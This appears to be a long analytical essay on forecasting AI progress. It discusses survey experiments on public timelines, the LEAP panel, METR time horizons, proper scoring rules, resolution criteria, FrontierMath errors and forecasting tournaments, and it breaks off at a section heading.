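Few members of the public follow time horizons, and most are more likely to hear that experts expect some kind of AI by a certain year. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how 2,440 US adults would respond to such news. Three groups read about job losses from "transformative AI", each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group read no timeline.

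The survey took place in March 2024, so the earliest date was less than three years away. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the text described expert predictions that machines could replace workers from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, rated their worry and gave their views on several policies.

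Taken together, the three texts modestly increased concern about technological unemployment. The choice of date made little difference. Shorter timelines didn't generally increase either concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

It is less clear how much people's expected dates changed. The university reports that participants who read about rapid AI development predicted automation somewhat sooner, but also that shorter timelines did not meaningfully change their views on when job losses would occur. Both statements could be true if the dates moved only slightly.

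Menon and Zhang conclude that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn", but distrust of the message would produce the same result. For example, someone might think mass automation by the end of 2026 has a 5% chance of happening. Experts make bold predictions about AI whether or not these come true, so this person might expect a 90% chance of seeing such a prediction if it was right and a 60% chance if it was wrong. Reading it should then raise their belief from 5% to about 7%. Anyone who had already seen similar predictions in the news should move even less.

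One result favours distrust over stubbornness as an explanation. Of the three texts, only the one with the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, and the researchers suggest that people may have found the later date more credible. Stubbornness should have weakened the effect of all three texts equally. But the result could easily be chance, because a significant effect for one date and insignificant effects for the others don't show that the dates had different effects.

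Another possibility is that nearness matters less than Menon and Zhang expected. They drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. When many laboratories jointly repeated the theory's main experiments, most of the effects were close to zero. If the theory is weak in general, the small effect of the dates has little to do with AI.

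People who dismissed the 2026 date were right, since AI has not replaced workers on anything like that scale, but they may not have weighed the prediction carefully. To find out, researchers could ask participants how often they think such expert predictions come true, and compare each person's revision with the one their answer implies. They would also need to record each person's belief before and after the message. Menon and Zhang asked each participant only once and compared group averages, which could hide some people moving their dates earlier and others later.

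### Nine months of the LEAP panel

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes it possible to track individual revisions. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, panellists forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040. They assigned a probability to each level of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

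The Forecasting Research Institute compared the average expected level for people who answered both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

A rise of 0.07 is equivalent to everyone moving 7 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from "decade" to "century". The superforecasters' shift is equivalent to moving 39 points. They began closer to the public than to the experts and ended much closer to the experts, and their gap with the public doubled from 0.32 to 0.64.

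The public barely revised its forecast, although AI's scores in mathematics and programming rose much faster over this period than any of the groups had forecast. That may have been reasonable, because the question was about social impact, and those scores are only indirect evidence of it. AI still had no large effect on GDP or employment, so someone who gave more weight to the economy than to benchmarks had little reason to revise. Nobody will know which group was closer until 2040. The superforecasters' larger revision may also reflect how low they started.

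The individual changes were much larger than the averages suggest. 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. A change that large is equivalent to moving all of one's probability up or down a level. Everyone had lived through the same nine months of AI news, so it is odd that nearly as many people made large downward revisions as large upward ones. Some may have had good reasons, but others probably read the scale differently the second time or couldn't remember their earlier answer.

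People who were still answering in LEAP's eighth wave are probably more interested in AI than those who had dropped out. They had also spent months reading background material and making forecasts, which most people never do, so the panel may be becoming less representative of the public. Without a similar group that skipped the earlier surveys, nobody can separate the effect of AI news from the effect of taking part. The institute's summary also gives no margin of error for the changes, and a change of 0.07 could well be indistinguishable from zero.

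### Exponential growth bias

People may also revise too little because of exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant factor. The University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* illustrates this with a choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times. The article gives the penny's final value as more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion.

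Meikle and Bonner argue in *Unaware and Unaccepting* that this bias leads people to underestimate AI, and that people reject the unwelcome consequences of rapid growth even when they chose the growth rate themselves. Meikle had tested both ideas in a 2018 doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting*, using six studies with Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk.

In one of the six studies, 455 people guessed, without calculating, how much a $1 bank deposit would be worth after 20 and 40 years. At 10% growth a year, 61% guessed too low for 20 years and 79% for 40 years. When the money doubled every year, 92% guessed too low for 20 years. The right answer was about $1.05 million, and the typical guess was off by $1.03 million.

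This is good evidence that people can't extrapolate exponential growth in their heads, but it doesn't show that they form AI timelines by extrapolating. Another of Meikle's studies suggests they don't. Meikle predicted that exponential growth bias would lead lay people to expect AI later than experts do, but found the reverse. The median lay participant gave even odds that machines could do most human professions by 2040, compared with about 2045 for experts in an earlier survey. For a computer that could pass as human in an hour's typed conversation, the lay date was 2030 and the experts' was 2040.

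Meikle also found that people underestimated what AI could already do. In September 2017, the median participant expected AI to beat a professional at poker in 2020, but it had done so earlier in 2017. Participants made this error because they had missed the news, so a better understanding of exponential growth would not have corrected it.

One of Meikle's examples now counts against the argument, because the lay forecast looks better than the expert's. In a pilot, 100 people gave 2055 as their median date for self-driving cars to cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who claimed to be more pessimistic than most experts, had told Meikle that it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030. It didn't happen in 2025, and LEAP's typical expert expects driverless cars to provide only 20% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, let alone 90% of all driving.

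#### Refusing one's own conclusion

Meikle tested whether 802 participants would accept what their own estimates of computer progress implied. One group estimated how intelligent computers were compared with humans, and by what percentage computers improved each year. The survey then calculated how the two would compare after 50 years. Someone who said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent, and that computers improved by 50% a year, was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants rated their agreement with this conclusion from 1 to 7. The other group answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans.

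Average agreement that computers would overtake humans was 4.29 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, compared with 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of 50% a year or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. People were a little more reluctant to accept the conclusion about humans, but "refusal" is too strong a word because the average participant still leaned slightly towards accepting it.

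Reluctance can also be reasonable. The participants had said how fast computers were improving, but they hadn't said the rate would stay the same for 50 years. It makes sense to doubt a premise that leads to an absurd conclusion, and it isn't clear what "600,000 times more intelligent" would mean. The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't isolate wishful thinking either, because it is easier to believe that computers will outdo a chimpanzee than a human.

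Ratings of agreement are also a poor way to measure timelines. In Meikle's last study, participants read that computers would either assist or replace humans in essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055, depending on the growth rate they had been shown. Average agreement was 3.99 for 4516 and 3.63 for 2055, a difference of about a third of a point for dates nearly 2,500 years apart. Whether the outcome sounded pleasant mattered more, with averages of 4.09 for the desirable version and 3.48 for the unpleasant one.

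### When AI will do a day's work

LEAP's spring 2026 survey is a better test because panellists forecast both a number and a date on the same scale, METR's 80% time horizon. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Panellists forecast the best figure at the end of 2026 and the year in which AI would reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more.

The public's median for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, which is one doubling in a little over eight months. Getting from 1.5 hours to 8 takes

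$$\log_2\left(\frac{8}{1.5}\right)\approx 2.4$$

doublings. At a constant pace they would take about 20 months and finish at the end of 2027. If the horizon instead rose in a straight line, by 1.5 hours every eight months or so, it would reach 8 hours in the spring of 2029. The public's median answer was 2037. The same calculation for the other two groups gives:

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | 8 hours at constant doubling | 8 hours on a straight line | Median forecast for 8 hours |
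|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | April 2029 | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | July 2028 | 2028 |

Exponential growth bias could explain the superforecasters' date, which is close to a straight-line extrapolation, but it can't explain the public's, which is eight years later than that. For the horizon to grow from 3 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2037, its doubling time would have to lengthen from eight months to about seven years.

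The two medians can come from different people, so they don't show that any one person held such odd beliefs. Suppose three people forecast 2, 3 and 5 hours for the end of 2026, and gave 2029, 2045 and 2037 as their dates for 8 hours. The group's medians are 3 hours and 2037, but nobody gave that pair of answers. But this can't fully explain the public's late date. Even a forecast of only 2 hours by the end of 2026 implies 8 hours in 2030 if the doubling time stays constant, or in 2035 if growth is linear. The half of the public who answered 2037 or later must have expected almost no progress in 2026, or a sharp slowdown afterwards.

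Expecting a slowdown is reasonable. A forecaster might give a 45% chance that progress on long tasks stalls for decades and a 55% chance that the doubling continues at roughly its recent pace. Their median is the date by which 50 of those 55 percentage points have accumulated, so it falls near the late end of the dates they consider possible without a stall. It could be years after the date they think most likely. LEAP's question may also have seemed harder than a horizon of exactly 8 hours, since it mentioned tasks of 8 hours "or more".

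METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data on models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line did. It has seen no sign of growth levelling off since, although a curve that later flattens also looks exponential early on. Fithian found that longer tasks are only slightly harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Above that range, each doubling in human time makes tasks harder for AI by roughly the same amount, so the stretch from 1.5 to 8 hours should not be unusually easy.

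The public's forecast for the end of 2026 was out of date before the survey closed. On 8 May METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, about double the 1.5 hours that panellists saw. The 1.5-hour figure was probably already too low, because the record changes only when METR publishes a measurement, and it had not measured several recent models. The new record therefore doesn't mean that AI's ability doubled in 18 days.

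By November, press reports put the best models' time horizon at about a working week. If that is the horizon at 50% success, which METR uses for its main figures, the horizon at 80% success is much lower. In the spring, the best 50% horizon was about 12 hours, eight times the best 80% horizon. At the same ratio, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of 5 hours, which is more than any group's median for the end of 2026 but still short of 8 hours. This is a rough guess, because METR has changed its tasks since the spring, and the title of its November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

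The public's date may be more accurate for ordinary work than for METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons, extrapolated from other benchmark scores, with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. METR warns that its tasks are much tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that a computer can't score. 2037 is probably far too late for METR's benchmark, but it could be a reasonable answer from someone who has watched AI struggle with messy office work and took LEAP's question to be about work like that.

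### Learning from one success or failure

Most people learn what AI can do by using it or by hearing about something impressive or stupid it did. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, tested what people infer from a single example. They argue that people judge AI as they would judge a person, which can mislead them badly.

When a person fails an easy question, it is strong evidence that they are weak at the subject. Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong students fail an easy question 2% of the time and weak students 30%. On a hard question, strong students fail 50% of the time and weak students 90%. If the student fails the easy question, the chance that they are strong drops from 50% to 6%, whereas failing the hard one lowers it only to 36%. Solving the easy question raises the chance only to 58%, while solving the hard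 one raises it to 83%.

These inferences go wrong if different questions are hard for AI than for people. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 questions from an international school mathematics test to ChatGPT and to human volunteers. ChatGPT got 82% right and the humans 67%. A question's difficulty for humans had no detectable relationship with whether ChatGPT got it right.

The researchers then paid other participants for accurate predictions. Of these, 911 predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 predicted a randomly chosen person's. On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of success, which was almost exactly right. But they gave it better chances on questions that humans find easy, which made them too optimistic about the easy questions and too pessimistic about the hard ones. Their predictions barely distinguished the questions ChatGPT would get right from those it would get wrong,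 explaining 0.2% of the variation in its performance, compared with 39% for predictions about people.

Participants also saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one question before revising their prediction for another. A failure lowered their expectations more if the question was easy for humans, and a success raised them more if it was hard. They revised their predictions about a person in the same way. But ChatGPT's mistakes on easy questions were no more informative than its mistakes on hard ones, so people who took them as a sign of general incompetence were overreacting to weak evidence.

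If people form timelines in this way, the example they happen to see could make their timelines longer or shorter. Someone who watches a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may decide that AI is decades away from doing serious science. Someone who reads that AI has proved a famous theorem may assume that it can already do an office assistant's job. Dreyfuss and Raux make a similar argument about firms, using a mathematical model in which firms that judge AI as they would a person adopt it later than they should, and then use it even for tasks that people do better.

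Judging how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people works on some tasks, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim it is always a mistake. METR can calculate time horizons only because AI fails more often on software tasks that take people longer. A person who assumes that a week-long programming project is harder for AI than an hour-long one will usually be right. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment tested one chatbot on school mathematics, with one example at a time, and didn't ask anyone to predict a date. People who see hundreds of successes and failures may learn where AI's difficulties differ from their own, though Dreyfuss and Raux cite other research in which people were surprisingly slow to abandon a wrong idea of how something works, even after repeated evidence against it.

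## Scoring rules and criteria fixed in advance

Someone who sees a chatbot fail and decides that AI is decades away from doing serious science may never learn whether that was a good forecast, because nobody recorded it or agreed on what would prove it wrong. Tournament organisers record forecasts as numbers and decide beforehand what will settle each question and how they will score the answers.

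### From question to score

Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) is a typical tournament question about AI. It concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Good Judgment Open specified in advance that it would take the score from a particular column of the Center for AI Safety's online dashboard at about 5 p.m. New York time on 18 December. It opened the question on 6 February and told forecasters that the best score so far was 38.3%. Forecasting closes about 14 hours before the score is read.

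Some questions start out much vaguer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes how panellists in LEAP's first survey wrote, in their own words, what they expected AI to still be bad at in 2030. The organisers sorted the answers into seven limitations, such as hallucination and lack of long-term memory. In the next survey, panellists forecast what share of the panel's experts would consider each limitation serious at the end of 2030. Careful drafting doesn't always prevent ambiguity. LEAP's organisers had to discard a question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

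Forecasters on Good Judgment Open can change their answers for ten months, while LEAP's panellists can do so only for a short time after each survey comes out. Organisers who allow updates must decide which forecasts to score. Suppose Tomás gives an event a 40% chance for the first 50 days of a 100-day question and 80% for the last 50, and the event happens. His daily Brier score is 0.36 in the first half and 0.04 in the second, so his average is 0.20. If only the last forecast counted, he would score 0.04, and everyone would do best to wait until the final day. Averaging over all the days rewards people for being right early, when a forecast is most useful.

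Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project decided the outcomes and chose the scoring method for the volunteer survey whose 2025 results Epoch AI analysed. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for this reason. Anonymity removes the public credit for a good score, but a resolver who also forecasts may still prefer to have been right. The closing time can also be unclear. The 2026 survey closed at the end of 25 January "anywhere on Earth", and readers' comments mentioned three different time zones.

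### Why honesty gives the best expected score

One line of algebra proves that the Brier score is proper, meaning that it rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ but reports $p$. She expects a score of $(1-p)^2$ with probability $q$ and $p^2$ with probability $1-q$, which gives

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q-2pq+p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

She can't change $q(1-q)$, which reflects her uncertainty about the event. The other term is the squared distance between her report and her belief, so it is zero if she is honest and positive otherwise. The table shows the expected scores for someone who believes 70% and gives one of three different reports, under the Brier score and two other rules. Lower is better in every column.

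| Report | Brier score | Plain distance from outcome | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by forecasting 100%.

The logarithmic score is proper. It is $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't, so the expected score is $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is

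$$\frac{1-q}{1-p}-\frac{q}{p},$$

which is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it. The expected score is therefore lowest when $p=q$.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that there are infinitely many proper rules, so organisers need a reason other than properness to choose one. The rules differ, for example, in how heavily they penalise misplaced certainty. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong receives a penalty of 1 on that question under the Brier rule, but an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule, which no number of good forecasts can offset. Organisers who use the logarithmic rule therefore often stop people from entering 0 or 100%.

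The logarithmic score also gives forecasters more reason to distinguish between small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster believes that an AI catastrophe has a 0.1% chance but reports 1%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for this exaggeration is about 1/500 of the penalty for reporting 90% when the forecaster believes the chance is 70%. Under the logarithmic score, it is about 1/23. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists ten challenges for tournaments on threats to humanity, where a tenfold difference in a tiny probability can matter a great deal. One of the challenges is choosing a scoring rule that encourages such fine distinctions.

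LEAP's organisers use the Brier score for probabilities and another proper rule for percentiles. For a 25th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 for each point the forecast is too high and 0.25 for each point it is too low. If someone's 25th percentile for the share of work hours assisted by AI is 9%, the penalty is 3 if the result is 5% and 1 if the result is 13%. Raising the forecast slightly lowers the penalty by 0.25 per point if the outcome is higher than the forecast, and raises it by 0.75 per point if the outcome is lower. These effects balance on average when the outcome is three times as likely to be higher as lower, which is what a 25th percentile means.

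Proper scoring rules reward honesty, but the reward can be small. If a tournament pays $100 minus 100 times the Brier score, reporting 80% instead of an honest 70% costs only $1 on average. A cautious person might report 50%, which guarantees $75, rather than accept an uncertain payment averaging $79. Researchers can remove this reason to hedge by offering a fixed prize and letting the score determine the chance of winning it. But *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) found that telling participants about the incentives in such a scheme made their reports less truthful, with errors tending towards the middle of the scale. Organisers who survey the public may do better to tell participants that honest answers earn the most, and give the formula only to those who ask.

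### Prizes that go only to the winner

Most forecasting contests rank people and reward only the best, so reporting an honest forecast can lower someone's chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the one who believes 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen. By her own estimate, this raises her chance of winning from 20% to 80%, though it makes her expected Brier score slightly worse.

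Contestants have even more reason to exaggerate in a large field. Suppose a hundred contestants all know that each of ten unrelated questions has a 70% chance of a yes. If everyone reports 70%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning a random draw. If one of them, Greta, instead reports 100% on every question, her expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30, but she has a 15% chance of winning outright, which happens if at least nine of the ten events occur. This gamble works especially well on AI questions because they tend to resolve the same way. If one breakthrough decided all ten, Greta would win 70% of the time.

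Witkowski and colleagues credit the main analysis of this problem to Lichtendahl and Winkler, who showed in 2007 that forecasters competing for rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Andrew Landgraf took rank into account when he won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a data science website. He modelled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games, then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical tournament, also rewarded rank by giving its top forecasters the title of "superforecaster" and a free trip to a conference. Scoring people on many questions makes lucky gambles less likely to succeed, but it doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. LEAP's organisers acknowledge that large prizes for top performers could encourage extreme forecasts.

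Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty can't always be strictly the best strategy in a contest that picks its winner without randomness. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a higher chance of winning. With two contestants, each starts with a 50% chance of the prize, and the lottery adds half the difference between their Brier scores to the better forecaster's chance and subtracts it from the other's. In the example above, the forecaster who believes the probability is 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%.

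The drawback is that this lottery awards the prize for a single question almost at random. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, so the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows. But this version guarantees honest forecasts only if learning the answer to one question wouldn't change anyone's forecast on another, and that condition fits questions about AI benchmarks poorly.

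Exaggeration may harm the group's forecast less than it harms the exaggerator's. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. When each person holds a different piece of the evidence, the average of honest forecasts tends to be too cautious, and exaggeration offsets this. Organisers can instead move the average of honest forecasts away from 50% themselves, so that they know the size of the correction.

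### What fixed criteria prevent

A scoring rule is useful only if people can agree on whether a forecast came true. Suppose an executive said in 2024 that AI would "transform mathematics" by 2027. After AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the executive could claim to have been right, but critics could object that the proof doesn't count because a mathematician guided the AI. If AI had proved nothing, the executive could still have cited students' use of chatbots for homework. According to *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*, most real-world forecasts are unclear about both the event and the forecaster's confidence in it.

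Written criteria prevent this by specifying, before anyone knows the result, what evidence will count. But organisers still have to choose that evidence, and their choice can matter more than anything the forecasters know about AI. "AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem" could mean that a computer has checked the proof, that a journal has published it, or that the Clay Mathematics Institute has awarded the prize. The Riemann proof passed its computer check on 21 November 2026. If a journal publishes it in mid-2028, the earliest possible award would be in mid-2030, because the institute waits at least two years after publication.

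| Evidence required | Earliest date | Solved by end of 2027? | Solved by end of 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | November 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Journal publication | Mid-2028 (assumed) | No | Yes |
| Clay Institute's award | Mid-2030 | No | Only if the award comes promptly |

LEAP's median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027. For the same mathematical result, that forecast would score 0.81 if the criteria require only a computer-checked proof and 0.01 if they require the award.

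LEAP's criteria require credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. The help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that the AI's part was original, important, and probably impossible without AI. Without credible reports from the institute, the answer is no.

These criteria are much better than the executive's claim, but they are still ambiguous. Many panellists assumed that the institute would have to award the prize, though the wording requires only a report that a solution exists. It also doesn't specify whether the solution or the report must come before the deadline. If the institute confirms in 2029 that AI helped to find a solution in 2026, the organisers could reasonably settle the 2027 question either way. The computer check is the best evidence of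 what AI could do by a given date, because the award also depends on how quickly the institute acts.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's organisers ran into a different problem when they asked about AI progress as a whole. They described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would then choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the organisers' first report, in November 2025, described this predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

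Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake, and the pseudonymous writer titotal set it out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. A share of votes is not a probability. Suppose Vera gives rapid progress a 30% chance. She thinks that 90% of panellists will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 10% will choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

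$$0.3\times 90\%+0.7\times 10\%=34\%.$$

Although she believes 30%, her best answer is 34% if the organisers score her by squared error. If they use absolute error, her best answer is 10%, because that is the more likely of the two results.

The 23% doesn't show how likely the experts thought rapid progress was unless we also know how they expected the panel to answer. An expert who gave rapid progress a 6% chance, and expected 70% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happened and 20% if it didn't, would answer 23%. An expert who gave it about a 33% chance, and expected 60% and 5%, would give the same answer.

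It is also unclear which question people answered. The scenarios ran to several pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and the superforecaster David Mathers admitted misreading the question. If most panellists made the same mistake, the original report may have been closer to their beliefs than the corrected one. Bouchard also pointed out that even the "slow" scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected less progress than that had no better option than "slow".

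The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question on the grounds that people may disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, and a vote gives the organisers something they can score. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other supporting evidence. titotal accepts that the mistake affects only one question out of 18, but considers it a key one, and suggests asking panellists for their own probability as well as a forecast of the vote. That seems clearly right, because readers of the report wanted to know the probability, even though only the forecast of the vote can be scored.

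### Errors in FrontierMath

Many FrontierMath problems contained errors, although the benchmark had looked like a much safer basis for a question because a computer marks every answer right or wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the final figure was 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the organisation corrected 135 of the original 350 problems, removed 12, and released the remaining 338 as a new version on 12 June.

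Forecasters had expected some errors, but probably not this many. One reason listed for a lower forecast on Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* was an error rate of "probably 10%". Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher on the new version, though the models ranked similarly.

The test had changed before. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, in November 2025 the organisation let models process ten times as much text on each problem, because they kept reaching the limit. In January 2026 it adjusted several models' scores after finding faults in two of the hardest problems. One fault was in the program that marked the answers, so correct solutions had been losing marks.

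Organisers had planned for such changes in incompatible ways:

- Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, a question on a site where people bet play money, uses the new version if it is of "comparable difficulty", and Lifland has the final decision.
- For another Manifold question, only the original benchmark counts.
- Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September* covered four benchmarks. Metaculus settled three and annulled the part about FrontierMath's hardest problems, quite possibly because of the revision.
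- LEAP's organisers promised to have models tested on the problems as they stood in April 2025 or, if that proved impossible, to consult at least three outside experts.

LEAP's rule makes it harder to compare its panel's forecasts with the 94% that AI had reached by September 2026, because that score came after the revision. Of the 300 problems in LEAP's question, 128 had errors. If models could get no marks for these, a model that solves 94% of sound problems would score about 54% on the original set. That is above the public's median forecast of 50% for the end of 2030, but well below the experts' 75%.

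This is a worst case, since a model may sometimes work out the intended question behind a faulty problem. Still, the experts' forecast may not yet have failed under the rule they were given. But it is a poor forecast of AI's mathematical ability, because the experts presumably had sound problems in mind, and AI can now solve nearly all of those.

### Questions too distant to resolve

A forecast about 2060 can't be checked until 2060, which is too late to teach the forecaster much or help anyone decide whom to trust today. Karger and colleagues propose a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into two teams and score each team on how well it predicts the other team's median forecast. The results are available within days.

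The idea behind reciprocal scoring goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. The obvious objection is that this rewards agreement even when the agreed answer is wrong. Suppose that in the summer of 2025 one expert had realised that AI would soon pass 90% on FrontierMath, while another had guessed that most experts would say 75% for 2030. If both had entered those figures, the second would have won under reciprocal scoring. The first could have won only by entering the mistaken answer they expected from the other experts instead of their own forecast.

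Karger and colleagues reply that if the teams can't communicate, and each knows that the other is trying to be right, each can best predict the other's answer by working out the true one. They recognise that teams might collude or settle on a lazy answer such as 50%, and want rules that make both impractical or unattractive. They would also ask forecasters for their own view alongside their prediction of the other team's, so that dissenting forecasts are at least recorded. They call the method a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias or helps to predict real outcomes.

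Karger and colleagues report that reciprocal scores and ordinary accuracy scores are highly correlated in the short run. This is some evidence that reciprocal scoring rewards accuracy on questions that skilled forecasters mostly get right. It is much weaker evidence for questions about AI, because experts and superforecasters have both expected too little progress in mathematics and programming, and reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that both teams share.

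A vote by a future panel is less vulnerable to this objection. LEAP's panellists in 2030 will have seen five more years of AI, so a forecaster who tries to agree with them is deferring to people who know more. The organisers have promised to recruit a similar mixture of experts if the present panel is unavailable. Some of the voters may have made forecasts themselves and could be tempted to vote for the scenario they predicted, though one vote among many would make little difference.

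The vote still isn't much of an incentive unless it takes place within a forecaster's lifetime. LEAP's question about AGI depends on whether most panellists agree that it exists before 2100, when most of today's panellists will be dead. LEAP's organisers don't plan to resolve the question about AI's place on the Technological Richter Scale, because they consider it inherently subjective. In the first survey they instead offered ten prizes of $200 for thoughtful explanations. The superforecasters' large revision on that scale and the public's tiny one therefore both start from answers that weren't rewarded for accuracy.

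Karger and colleagues also suggest scoring people on early signs of a distant outcome. In 2015 experts nominated three early signs of a "fourth industrial revolution", in which AI severely disrupts white-collar work by about 2040. They looked for signs closely tied to that outcome but not to one another, so that each would add new information. Organisers can score forecasts of such signs within a few years. But a good score shows only that someone can predict the signs. The link between the signs and mass disruption is itself a forecast, and nobody can check it until about 2040.

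## What tournaments do to accuracy and to partisan disagreement

A forecasting tournament can produce forecasts far better than the public's without improving anyone's judgement. Suppose 1,000 people enter a tournament that makes none of them better or worse at forecasting. After a year, the organisers pick the 20 with the best scores, average their forecasts on the next set of questions and publish the averages. These will probably be much more accurate than a typical entrant's forecasts.

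Selection and averaging explain all of the improvement in this example. Real tournaments may also make entrants more accurate by training them or by scoring them, since people who are scored have a reason to be careful and can see their mistakes. A tournament that only finds good forecasters doesn't change other people's beliefs unless they read and trust the results.

### The Good Judgment Project

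Most of the evidence comes from one research team, the Good Judgment Project. It competed in a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015 on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's leader before 2012. Five university groups started the tournament, each with its own volunteers. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that the project was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four. The project also ran experiments during the tournament, in which it randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions.

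These volunteers were very unlike the general public. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project recruited them through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. They needed a university degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Of those who did, 83% were men and 64% had some postgraduate training. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) adds that participants were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. Most spent several hours a week on their forecasts. They were paid $150 or $250 a year regardless of accuracy, and the only reward for accuracy was a place on a leaderboard.

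Random assignment makes comparisons between groups of volunteers reliable, but it can't show how the treatments would affect other people. Someone with no degree and little interest in world politics might gain more from an hour's training because they have more to learn, or less because they would click through it without paying attention.

### Training and teamwork

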